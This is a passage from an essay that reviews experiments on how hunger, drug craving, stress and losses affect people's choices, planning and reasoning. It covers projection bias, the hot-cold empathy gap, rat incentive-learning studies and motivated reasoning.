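Two years later, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured the effect that Loewenstein had called mild. They offered free snacks to workers in Amsterdam banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university. The workers chose from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars a week before the snack would arrive. Some chose just after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also told them whether the snack would come after lunch or late in the afternoon. This gave four groups of 50, and the table shows how many in each chose an unhealthy snack.

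| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

(Counts elsewhere in the paper put the 42 at 44 and the 56 at 54.)

Present hunger influenced the choice but did not fully determine it, since the figures differ within each column and within each row. Suppose 78 and 26 per cent reflect what people want when their state will not change. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full then went 16 points too high, out of a possible 52, and full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry went 22 points too low. The present state therefore had roughly a third of the influence, though this measure is crude because it counts people, not how strongly they wanted something.

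Hunger had more than a mild effect on the workers' choices, but it was far from fully determining them. The hungry workers took into account that they would be full, and their choices changed a great deal as a result.

A week later the experimenters came back and let everyone choose again, claiming not to know what they had picked before. Most of those who had asked for fruit switched to something unhealthy, including 82 per cent of those who were now hungry. Almost nobody switched the other way. Even among workers who were full on both occasions, about 70 per cent (inferred from the counts) took an unhealthy snack, compared with the 26 per cent who had asked for one. Having the snack available immediately therefore changed choices more than being hungry a week in advance did. Loewenstein was right that the largest distortions concern the present, but hunger can't explain much of the switching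 among workers who had just eaten, and seeing the chocolate may have been enough to change their minds.

His claim that hunger affects only choices about food has less support. Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which some participants fasted for ten hours and others ate within two hours of the test. Both groups then made choices such as whether to take five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. According to Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach*, people would normally wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only 3 days when hungry, and hunger also made them less patient for rewards that could not relieve it. Every choice included an immediate reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether hunger also distorts choices between two later dates.

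### Opioids, cigarettes and labour

Drug cravings seem to have a larger effect on choices about the future. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) summarises an experiment by Badger and colleagues on 13 people with heroin addictions who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, on a fixed schedule. The patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they chose just before receiving a dose, and so were craving one, but at $35 when they chose just after. Craving patients would give up $75 for an immediate extra dose.

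Patients who were craving therefore valued a dose five days away at 80 per cent of an immediate one. Patients who had just received a dose valued the later one at a little under 60 per cent of what craving patients did. All the patients knew that they would be due for a dose that day, so those who were craving when they chose probably had the more accurate idea of what it would be worth to them. The difference is therefore not good evidence that craving had taken control of plans for the following week. To detect such capture, the experimenters would also have had to offer a dose for a day when the patients expected to be comfortable. Of the experiments described here, only the one on snacks included a comparable condition. The sample was also very small, at thirteen people.

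Michael Sayette, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). A hot group came to the first session after 12 hours without smoking and had to hold a lit cigarette without taking a puff. A cold group smoked right up to the start and held a roll of tape. Both groups then stated the smallest sum for which they would delay smoking by five minutes in a second session, when everyone would have gone 12 hours without smoking and would be holding a lit cigarette. A third group came only to the second session, for comparison. At that session, the first two groups could revise their sums. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trouble Quitting?* reports that nearly half of the cold group asked for more, against a quarter of the hot group. Yong (2008), in *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*, adds that the hot group's price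 fell slightly and that none of the smokers was interested in quitting, which makes it less likely that the cold group named a low price to hold themselves to a resolution.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake a hot-cold empathy gap. People in one state fail to appreciate what they will want or do in the other. Experience does not seem to prevent it. In a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, which Loewenstein discusses, most expectant mothers said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, and most changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before. Nobody changed her mind before the pain started. If the women had simply been discounting the future hyperbolically, as in Ainslie's theory, some of them should have reversed as the birth approached.

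In the best-known experiment on sexual arousal, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2006) compared what 35 male students said about their sexual preferences and likely conduct when aroused and when not. The experiment adds little about planning because the sample is small and the men answered hypothetical questions instead of making choices that would bind them later.

### What craving does to value

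*The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value* (Konova, Louie and Glimcher, 2018) reports an experiment in which 44 people who had not eaten for four hours bid for 15 snacks out of a $5 allowance. The task could end after any round, and participants might then buy a snack based on a bid they had just made, so they had reason to bid what it was worth to them at that moment. After two rounds, each participant spent three minutes unwrapping or pouring, smelling and remembering one snack (a Snickers bar, a bag of Cheetos or a can of Coke). Their bids for that snack then rose by $0.66, or 38 per cent, and it typically moved from eighth to fourth place in their order of preference.

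Bids for the most similar other snack rose by $0.26, while bids for the least similar one hardly changed. So a craving of this strength does not make everything else lose its value, although a cocaine binge may. The effect also faded, at a rate that would have returned bids to normal in about two hours, which is long enough for someone to go to a petrol station and buy the snack.

In a second experiment, 45 other people bid on one, two, three, five or eight units of a snack. Craving tended to raise bids more for larger quantities, and in the model that fitted best, craving multiplied a snack's value rather than adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose one bar is normally worth $1 to someone and eight are worth $4. A craving that multiplies value by 1.4 adds 40 cents to the value of one bar and $1.60 to the value of eight. That person then has more reason to buy in bulk, and may still have bars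 left when the craving has passed.

Konova and colleagues designed the task so that people would think only about the present. To predict what a person with a craving will choose for next week, we also need to know how much of the multiplier they apply to that later choice.

### The projection-bias formula

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, supply a formula for this. They argue that people understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s. A person now in state s′ predicts that in a future state s the utility will be

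(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′).

If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person expects to want exactly what they want now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and α is one half. If she chooses while hungry for a time when she will be full, she values the snack at ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6. She therefore prefers it to a meal worth 4 to her in either state. When the time comes, she would rather have had the meal. She makes this mistake whenever α is above one quarter. If she instead chooses while full for a time when she will be hungry, she again values the snack at 6, so she turns it down for something worth 7 in either state, and later regrets it.

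The two errors may have unequal consequences, even though they look symmetrical. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people often have many opportunities to buy something durable and few to undo the purchase. If a person is in a hot state on one day in five, independently from day to day, and can buy on any of ten days, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of those days will be hot, and one is enough to lead to a purchase. A visceral state that only modestly influences each decision can therefore greatly influence what a person ends up owning.

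There is some evidence of this from real purchases. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examined orders for cold-weather items and estimated that customers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. A customer who orders a coat on a freezing day apparently expects to want it more than they do once it arrives. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (NBER, 2012) reports that buyers are more likely to choose a convertible in warm or sunny weather, and pay more for a house with a swimming pool when it is hot. Feeling cold is very different from craving heroin, but these people were spending their own money, sometimes a lot of it, and presumably knew that the weather would change.

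### A wrong prediction or a different chooser

Pope and Turner interpret projection bias without assuming that people mispredict how they will feel. A hungry person who picks chocolate for next week may know that they will be full then. Hunger has activated a shard for food, and that shard has more influence now than it will have when the chocolate arrives.

The formula fits both interpretations. Loewenstein and colleagues treat α as the size of a prediction error, but a shard theorist could equally treat it as the share of the decision that belongs to the shards active now, with the rest going to those that will be active later. The hungry woman gives the snack a value of 6 in either case, but the role of her planner differs. If she has mispredicted, her planner is aimed at her later wants but has bad information about them. If a food shard is choosing, her planner is partially captured,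 meaning that it has good information but partly serves her present hunger.

An experimenter could separate them by asking hungry people two things: which snack they want after lunch next week, and which snack they will prefer at that moment, with a payment if the forecast turns out to be right. If people mispredict, the forecast should be wrong in the same direction as the choice. If a different shard is choosing, the forecast should be accurate and the choice should still favour chocolate. The experimenter could then tell them what their colleagues actually prefer after lunch. Correct information should change the choice in the first case but not in the second. (A craving might also distort the forecast itself, which is why the payment is important.)

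Read and van Leeuwen asked people only to choose, so we can't tell how much of their result was due to misprediction. Other experiments show that people mispredict even when the error serves no present motive. In one by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded participants for accurately guessing the other group's price, so an owner who wanted the reward had no reason to overstate what a non-owner would pay. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners $4.39. Both groups were off by a little under half the difference between the two prices, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45.

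*Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that people make an error about visceral states such as fatigue similar to the one they make about owning a mug. Tired people explained past behaviour mainly by visceral influences. People who were not tired underestimated those influences and looked for other explanations, even when the experimenters told them to correct for their current state. They made this mistake about other people as well as about themselves. Misjudging how tired a stranger was last week would not serve any shard, so this looks like a failure of understanding.

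But misprediction cannot explain one result of the snack experiment. Workers who were hungry on both occasions could tell what they would want later by noticing what they wanted now. Some of them asked for fruit, but most of those took something else when it arrived. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is, and will demand self-control of themselves next week but not today. A shard theorist would expect something close to this, since the sight of the chocolate bars activates something that a question about next week does not. The economists' immediacy effect, an extra weight on whatever comes now, would explain it equally well.

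Both processes are probably real. So far, misprediction is better documented than the capture of planning by the active motive, and it can happen without that capture.

### What the cold planner gets wrong

The empathy gap is a problem for the dominance argument as well as for capture. The argument depends on people in a cold state foreseeing what a trigger would do to them and avoiding it. The patients who had just received buprenorphine and the smokers who had just had a cigarette were in a cold state, and they underestimated their future craving.

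Suppose someone who has given up smoking would gain 3 units of enjoyment from a party but lose 10 if she relapsed. The party has a 50% chance of setting off a craving, and she will always give in if it does. Her expected loss is 5, so she should stay at home. But if she believes, while calm, that she would resist half of these cravings, she expects to lose only 2.5 and goes. Addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model avoid such parties because the model assumes that they know the true odds when they are in the cold mode.

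Loewenstein points out that the gap has two opposite effects on commitments. People in a cold state find it easy to impose discomfort on their later selves because the discomfort seems unreal to them. This is why a smoker who has just had a last cigarette at the start of the trail can set off into the wilderness without any. But they also underestimate how strongly the discomfort will affect them, so they may not see why they need the commitment. Someone willing to put the alarm clock across the room may also think it unnecessary, because they are sure they will get up anyway.

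Memory is part of the difficulty. In a study by Morley, cited by Loewenstein, 59 per cent of people who recalled a painful event could remember something of how the pain felt. The rest remembered the event but not the sensation, and nobody felt the pain again while remembering it. People who give up a drug because it harmed them may find that this reason weakens as the memory fades. Loewenstein quotes the observation that many alcoholics who become sober have to get drunk again, often several times, before they accept how little control they have. He suggests that Alcoholics Anonymous helps by letting long-sober members hear from newcomers who are still suffering.

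One of the experiments he describes suggests that helping people in a cold state understand the hot state can have a large effect. Gold, who studied unprotected sex among gay men, thought that they could not remember or predict what the heat of the moment was like. He asked one group to recall, as vividly as possible, an occasion when they had not used a condom, to identify what they had told themselves at the time, and to judge how reasonable it seemed now. Afterwards, 17 per cent of this group had unprotected anal sex at least twice, compared with 41 per cent of men who had seen informational posters and 42 per cent of a control group.

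People in a hot state misjudge the future too, so a craving for something now can also affect their plans for later. A woman who craves chocolate tonight may buy three bars because she expects to want chocolate just as much tomorrow. The craving itself is only for chocolate tonight. She plans for tomorrow because she ordinarily cares about her later wants, but she misjudges what they will be. By the next evening she may not want chocolate at all, but two bars are in the cupboard, where she will see them whenever she makes tea.

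## Experiments on whether a strong motive uses planning or weakens it

Buying three chocolate bars instead of one involves a wrong forecast but hardly any planning, as does choosing next week's snack or naming a price for a delayed cigarette. These choices show what a person in a hot state wants, but not how well they can plan a way to get it. To test whether a motive captures planning, an experimenter has to measure planning itself, preferably planning for the thing the person wants. Few experiments have done this. Most measure planning for an unrelated reward, or measure only the drive, so the planning has to be inferred.

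### Stress and the two-step task

Psychologists often measure planning with a computer game that has two steps per round. In a typical version, the player first chooses between symbols A and B. A usually leads to a green screen and occasionally to a yellow one, and B does the reverse. The player then makes a second choice on that screen and may win some money. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (2025), a review, explains how the rare transitions separate two kinds of learning. Model-free learning strengthens whatever action came before a reward. Model-based learning also uses knowledge of which screen each symbol usually leads to, so it is a short form of planning.

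Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the yellow screen by chance and wins. A player who learns only from reward will tend to choose A again, but a planner will switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to yellow. If A leads to green 70 per cent of the time, B leads to yellow 70 per cent of the time, and the player now expects to win on 40 per cent of visits to green and 60 per cent of visits to yellow, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 of a prize and B is worth 0.54. Over many rounds, an experimenter can estimate how much each kind of learning contributes to someone's choices, and most people use a mixture of the two.

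In 2013, Ross Otto and colleagues had people play this game after holding an arm in ice-cold water, a standard way of causing stress. The stronger a person's bodily stress response, the less they relied on planning, but their model-free learning was about the same as without stress. Planning declined less in people with a large working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. *Trait impulsivity and acute stress interact to influence choice and decision speed* (2020), a later analysis of the same data, treats this loss of planning under stress as established.

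Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* (2017), 26 people put a hand in painfully cold water and 26 had a milder treatment. The stressed group earned less and chose the better first-step option less often, but this was because model-free learning became stronger after bad outcomes, not because planning became weaker. There is also evidence that stress can hamper both kinds of learning when the environment changes quickly. *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making* (2017) found no overall relation between lifetime stress and planning. Planning was lower only in people who had been through a lot of stress and also had low cognitive speed, and this result just missed statistical significance when the researchers divided people into high-stress and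 low-stress groups.

Stress may also lead people to bypass planning. In Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf's (2009) version of the devaluation test, participants who had been through a stressful procedure before learning kept choosing a food even after they had eaten enough to tire of it. In a similar experiment with 112 people, the effect of stress depended on how much working memory a person had beforehand, which fits Otto's result.

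These results are evidence against a planner that works equally well in every state. They are much weaker evidence about what planning does for the active motive, because the players were planning to win small sums of money while the stress came from cold water. The scoring is also a problem, because Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that people who misunderstand the game can look partly model-free even when they are planning. Some of the apparent loss of planning could therefore be confusion about the rules.

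A better experiment would use a state with an obvious remedy, such as hunger, and offer that remedy as the reward. Suitable tasks already exist. According to the review on anorexia, researchers have given patients versions of the two-step game with money or food as the reward. Volunteers could play both versions once when hungry and once when full. If hunger captures planning, it should impair planning for money but leave planning for food intact or even improve it. If hunger weakens planning, both should get worse. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (2026) used three choice tasks, including one between tasty and healthy foods and another between sooner and later rewards, and found that hunger affected choice in some domains but not others. This makes it less likely that hunger impairs thinking in general, but none of the tasks required people to plan several steps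 ahead.

### Losses that stop the search

A motive can also affect planning by changing which possibilities a person considers. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a puzzle with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and finish with the highest total they could. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before making any move, so they couldn't decide each move after seeing the result of the last. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, more than anyone could check.

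Huys and colleagues wanted to know whether people stop thinking about a sequence when they come to a large loss in it, and so miss what comes after. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 140 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the first group, stopping at the large loss did not lower the best total a volunteer could reach, because there was always an equally good sequence without that loss. In the other two groups, it could lower that total considerably.

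In the best-fitting model, a person may stop searching after any move, with probability g after an ordinary move and s after a large loss. The person in effect multiplies the value of the remaining moves by 1 − g or 1 − s. In a hypothetical case, g is 0.2 and s is 0.6, and a sequence loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70. If the person stopped after the loss with only the ordinary probability g, they would value the sequence at −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42. With the higher probability s, they value it at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and would prefer a sequence that earns nothing.

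Of the 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. The groups that did worse by stopping early did it as much as the group that didn't, which is why Huys and colleagues call it a reflex. They also considered whether people felt losses more keenly than gains, which could lead to the same choices. If a gain of 140 follows a loss of 100, someone who stops at the loss counts the sequence as −100, and so would someone who looked to the end but felt the loss as 240. The volunteers did weigh the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gains, but this was far too little to explain their choices, and the reflex remained in models that allowed for the difference. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood stopped more often, though all the symptoms were mild.

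The aversion to loss weakened planning in an unusual way. People still planned, but their planning served the aversion badly, because people who refused to look past a loss ended up with less money. Their planning was otherwise good. A model in which people search every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of their choices, the best model predicted 91 per cent, and a model of pure habit did far worse than either. People could also accept a large loss when it came early in a short sequence. The reflex did the most damage in long sequences, which required more planning.

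The same puzzle produced a small case of bypass. One box was usually a step on the way to the largest gain. With only one move left, the volunteers could not reach that gain, and moving to the box lost 20 while the other move won 20. They still moved to the box about 40 per cent of the time, presumably because they had come to like it.

Losing money on a screen is mild compared with fear, and some evidence suggests that people do plan well to avoid harm. When people planned in a threatening context, recordings of their brains' magnetic fields showed renewed activity for the goal states they went on to choose. Fear may therefore prompt people to plan how to reach a safe place while making dangerous routes hard to think through. If so, a frightened person would plan competently unless the only good way out led through something frightening.

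### Craving and the imagination

The most detailed psychological theory of capture is about craving. In 2005, David Kavanagh, Jackie Andrade and Jon May proposed the elaborated intrusion theory, in which a craving has two stages. First, a thought of chocolate, for example, comes to mind. It seems to come from nowhere, but it is triggered by a cue, a bodily state or an association with something else. Many such thoughts pass. If the thought brings a flash of pleasure or a sense of lacking something, the person elaborates on it by picturing the chocolate and recalling how it tastes, and may start thinking about where to get some. Imagining the chocolate is briefly pleasant but makes its absence more noticeable, which prompts more imagining.

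The elaboration takes up working memory and mental imagery, which other tasks need too. The theory therefore predicts that people will do worse at an unrelated task while they are craving something, and that a task that occupies visual imagination will reduce the craving. Eva Kemps and colleagues found the first effect in women who craved chocolate. In experiments on the second, people watched a flickering pattern, shaped modelling clay or played Tetris, and their cravings usually became weaker. Tasks involving sounds or words tend to help less, so distraction probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Tetris has also reduced the cravings that students reported in daily life.

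These trials rely on people's own ratings of their cravings, and participants who have just spent several minutes on a strange task may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. A bigger problem for the question of planning is that picturing chocolate vividly is different from planning how to get it. The trials show that craving uses some of the mental abilities that planning needs, but not that someone with a craving plans how to satisfy it as well as they would plan something else, such as a trip to the dentist.

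If the theory is right, though, a craving may direct planning and weaken it at the same time. Suppose someone can hold four items in mind and picturing the chocolate takes up two. The craving keeps the person's thoughts on getting chocolate, but leaves room for only two other items, such as opening hours, bus times or excuses. This would not affect a short plan, but it would make a long one worse unless the person wrote it down or already knew it by heart.

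### Goals that take over the mind

Hans Marien and colleagues looked for a similar effect with ordinary goals. In six experiments published in 2012, they flashed words related to a goal, such as socialising or doing well academically, too briefly for participants to notice. Participants then did an unrelated task, such as suppressing a habitual response or finding errors in a text. These tasks required executive function, the abilities people use to hold back automatic responses, keep track of information and direct attention. Participants did worse when the words had activated a goal, especially if they valued that goal personally. The effect did not appear in tasks that required little executive function. Marien and colleagues concluded that the goal had "hijacked" executive function for its own pursuit.

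Two years later, Julie Huang and John Bargh built a general theory on findings of this kind. They modelled their "selfish goal" on the selfish gene, Richard Dawkins's idea that natural selection favours genes that spread even at some cost to the organism. In their theory, an active goal directs a person's attention, judgements and behaviour toward its own completion, whether or not that is good for the person. Once the person reaches the goal, its influence drops and another goal can take over, which is why someone can behave inconsistently within a single afternoon. This is close to a definition of capture, extended from cravings to goals of every kind, and far-sighted goals get no special priority in the use of mental resources.

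Much of the support for this theory comes from goal priming, in which an experimenter activates a goal by showing people related words or pictures, and this work has a poor record of replication. One of Bargh's best-known results was that people who had seen words about achievement in a puzzle did better on later tasks. Christine Harris and colleagues tried to reproduce this in two experiments, published in 2013, and failed both times. However, in 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies of word priming and found a modest average effect on behaviour, which was larger when people valued the primed goal. But an average over published studies is too high if failed experiments tend to stay unpublished, and a modest effect in the laboratory is weak support for a theory of what governs people's behaviour.

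Marien's experiments are less exposed to this criticism in one respect, since the effect was similar when participants knew which goal was active. But the experiments measured only the decline in performance on the unrelated task. Evidence for capture would also have to show a benefit to the active goal, for instance that participants who missed errors in a text while thinking about a party made better plans for the party.

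### Needs that an animal has never felt

Animal experiments can go further by creating a need that the animal has never had. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats to associate a metal lever with a disgusting taste. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall, with a sound, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever, on the other side, came before a squirt of sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever predicted nothing.

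After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt shortage. None of the rats had been short of salt before, and they had always found such strong salt water disgusting. The next day, the lever appeared without any salt water, and within seconds the rats were sniffing, grasping and gnawing it. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

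The rats had learned what the lever predicted while they had good reason to avoid it, and they could use that knowledge to serve a new motive as soon as they had one. This is good evidence that different motives draw on the same knowledge of the world. It makes it less likely that each motive has its own separate knowledge, as one version of shard theory allows.

The gnawing is poor evidence of planning, however, because it achieved nothing. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, classify the response as Pavlovian, meaning that a cue triggers it regardless of what it accomplishes. They argue that the rat's brain nevertheless used a model of the world to work out the cue's new value, by combining the memory that salt follows the lever with the body's present need for salt. If the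 brain had relied only on stored past values, the lever would have stayed repulsive until the rat had tasted salt in its new state. So the rats used some of the knowledge a planner would use, but without choosing a sequence of actions.

When an animal must act to get what it needs, a new motive often fails to direct its actions. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argued that a bodily state does not directly change the value of an outcome in goal-directed action. They argued that the animal has to learn what the outcome is worth in that state by consuming it in that state, which they call incentive learning. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, a forum post, describes one of their demonstrations. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later made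 them thirsty instead and disconnected both devices, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

The same thing happens when a need disappears. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and tested them when they were no longer hungry. The sated rats pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had already eaten the pellets while sated. A sated rat that keeps pressing may therefore be acting on what it believes the food is worth, rather than out of habit, because it hasn't learned that the pellets are less rewarding on a full stomach.

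After long training, eating pellets while sated no longer made the rats press less. Dickinson and colleagues traced this change to how often the rats had eaten pellets while hungry, not how much they had practised pressing the lever. When the rats got more experience of eating the pellets while sated, they pressed less again. They were still acting on what they had learned about the pellets, and that knowledge was slow to change, although the first result alone would have looked like a habit that bypassed planning.

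There are two proposed explanations for why the salt-deprived rats responded immediately when the thirsty ones didn't. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the planning system takes the value of an outcome from memories of enjoying or disliking it, so it can't value an outcome the animal hasn't yet experienced in its current state. The forum post instead proposes that the body's state affects only outcomes that are about to happen. The salt water came the instant the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

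In an early experiment by Balleine, rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but did not go on to open the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The smell of food at the flap could have caused this difference, though later work also found that incentive learning mattered less for actions closer to the food. Dickinson once had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, felt nauseous only when he saw it on the stalls, and gagged when he put some in his mouth.

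If the later steps of a plan respond to the body and the earlier ones to memory, a motive can take over the whole plan only after the animal has experience with it. A new motive can control the last step before it can control the first. The woman who craves chocolate has eaten it many times while craving it, so she has already learned the values she needs to plan a trip across the river. Such experience is probably less necessary for people than for rats, because someone can tell a person that salt tablets will help.

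### Two needs at once

Animals with two strong needs have to settle which one to act on. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, kept 15 mice short of both food and water and placed two spouts within equal reach, one for liquid food and one for water. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. The mice chose food many times in a row, then suddenly switched to choosing water many times in a row. If they had always served their greater need, they would soon have reduced it to the level of the other and then alternated between the two.

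When the needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice 93 per cent of the time for one reward and 91 per cent for the other, so runs averaged about 14 and 11 choices. The last choice predicted the next one better than the relative size of the two needs did. A mouse was more likely to switch as the neglected need became relatively stronger, but the probability of repeating generally stayed above 80 per cent.

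The experimenters recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice. In the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know what was coming, about 20 per cent of the neurons, spread widely across the brain, carried information about its next choice. The signal predicted the choice equally well after trials without a reward, so it was not only a trace of the last reward. It became less clear just before a switch. Richman and colleagues model this activity as a ball that moves randomly on a landscape with one well for hunger and another for thirst. A stronger need makes its well deeper, but random movement decides when the ball crosses to the other well. Stimulating the neurons that signal thirst sometimes made hungry mice switch to water, and those that switched went on choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation stopped.

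In these mice, the active motive is a lasting state of much of the brain, and it isn't always the strongest need. This stability is useful for planning. If each step of a plan took as long as one choice, a mouse with balanced needs would finish a five-step plan without switching goals 62 to 70 per cent of the time. But getting a drink took a single lick, so the experiment shows only that a planner would have had a stable goal. The result is also weaker evidence against pooling than it seems, because neither spout offered anything to the other need, so the mice couldn't compromise. Adding a third spout with a thin soup, slightly worse than food for hunger and slightly worse than water for thirst, would show whether thirst still influences a mouse in the middle of a run of food choices.

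Something closer to planning appears in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that represents places. When a rat pauses, cells there can fire in a rapid sequence that corresponds to a route through a maze, and many neuroscientists think this replay helps the animal plan. In an experiment with four rats, replay shifted away from what the animals needed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the active motive determined it. The rats ran in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. On days when they were thirsty, they mostly ran to the water but their replay shifted toward the food arm, and on hungry days it shifted toward the water. In 13 of the 15 changes from one need to the other, replay before the task moved in the opposite direction from behaviour.

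The shift was present before the rats had run the maze that day, so recent experience can't explain it. The rats may consider the less attractive option in order to reject it, in which case replay still serves the active motive. Replay may also preserve the memory of a route the rat isn't currently using. That would be a modest form of pooling, in which the brain maintains information relevant to an inactive need while the active need determines the route. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they do rule out the simplest version of capture, in which the planning system represents only the active motive's goal.

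### Intensity, kind of state and task

The best evidence that a strong motive weakens planning comes from studies of acute stress, when the task relies heavily on working memory and the reward is unrelated to the stress. There is also good evidence that people facing losses stop searching through possible plans too early. Neither result necessarily applies to craving or hunger. People want to escape the cold water used to cause stress and to avoid losing money, and stopping the search may be part of that reaction. Someone who craves something or is hungry has good reason to keep looking for what they want.

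Capture is the more plausible account for moderate appetites and valued goals, provided that the person already knows what the object is worth in that state. The evidence for capture is less direct than the evidence for bypass. Craving takes over imagery and working memory, and knowledge learned under one motive is available to another, but the decisive measurement of how hungry people plan for food is missing. Bypass is best supported when a cue is present and the reward seems only a moment away, as with the salt lever. Stress seems to encourage bypass even without such a cue.

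Experiments can tell us least about the effects of intensity, because ethics committees allow psychologists to do little more than have people spend a few minutes in cold water or miss a meal. Loewenstein's claim that decision-making breaks down at the highest intensities concerns states well beyond that. But weaker planning doesn't have to mean less success, because a strong motive can also make people more persistent. Suppose that a calm person gets each step of a ten-step plan right 98 per cent of the time, and a craving person 90 per cent. The calm person's plan works 82 per cent of the time and the craving person's only 35 per cent. If the calm person gives up after one failure but the craving person tries up to three times, the craving person succeeds 72 per cent of the time, which nearly makes up for the weaker planning.

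## Motivated reasoning: when thinking serves the wish of the moment

Someone who tries each step of a plan up to three times has several chances to change her mind. If she keeps going, her craving may be affecting her judgement as well as her plans, so that she still thinks she ought to have the chocolate. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a wish influences what a person concludes. It amounts to capture of judgement, because the motive sets the conclusion and the person looks for reasons to accept it. Researchers have studied motivated reasoning much more than planning under a craving, but often with political opinions, which last for years, while a craving may last only an evening.

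### From a wish to a conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal in reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough to support it. They search their memory for facts and rules that fit, and combine these into new beliefs if necessary. This search is biased, but people don't notice that they have retrieved only part of what they know, or that they would have retrieved something else if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

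Some of Kunda's best evidence comes from experiments she ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong. They led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked the students to recall their past behavior. Students who had come to value introversion produced more introverted memories, and did so faster. In a related experiment, both introverts and extraverts described themselves as more extraverted when they believed that extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

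The same limit appears in older research on people who act against their own opinions. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, participants told someone else that a boring task was a lot of fun. Afterwards they rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, when the usual rating was about −0.45. Praising the task had moved their opinion only about a third of the way from the usual rating to the top of the scale.

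Kunda thought her evidence for a biased memory search was suggestive but "by no means ironclad", since people might, for example, report flattering memories only to make a good impression. She also proposed a simple account of how the bias could arise. The motive may only lead people to ask themselves whether what they want to believe is true. They then reason as usual, and because people tend to look for confirmation of whatever they are considering, they find it. A craving might only need to make the woman ask "Have I earned something sweet?" for her to remember what a hard day she has had. If her concern for health had made her ask "Have I eaten too much sugar this week?", she would have remembered the biscuits. On this view, the same reasoning serves both motives and only the starting question differs, as we should expect if reasoning is a common resource.

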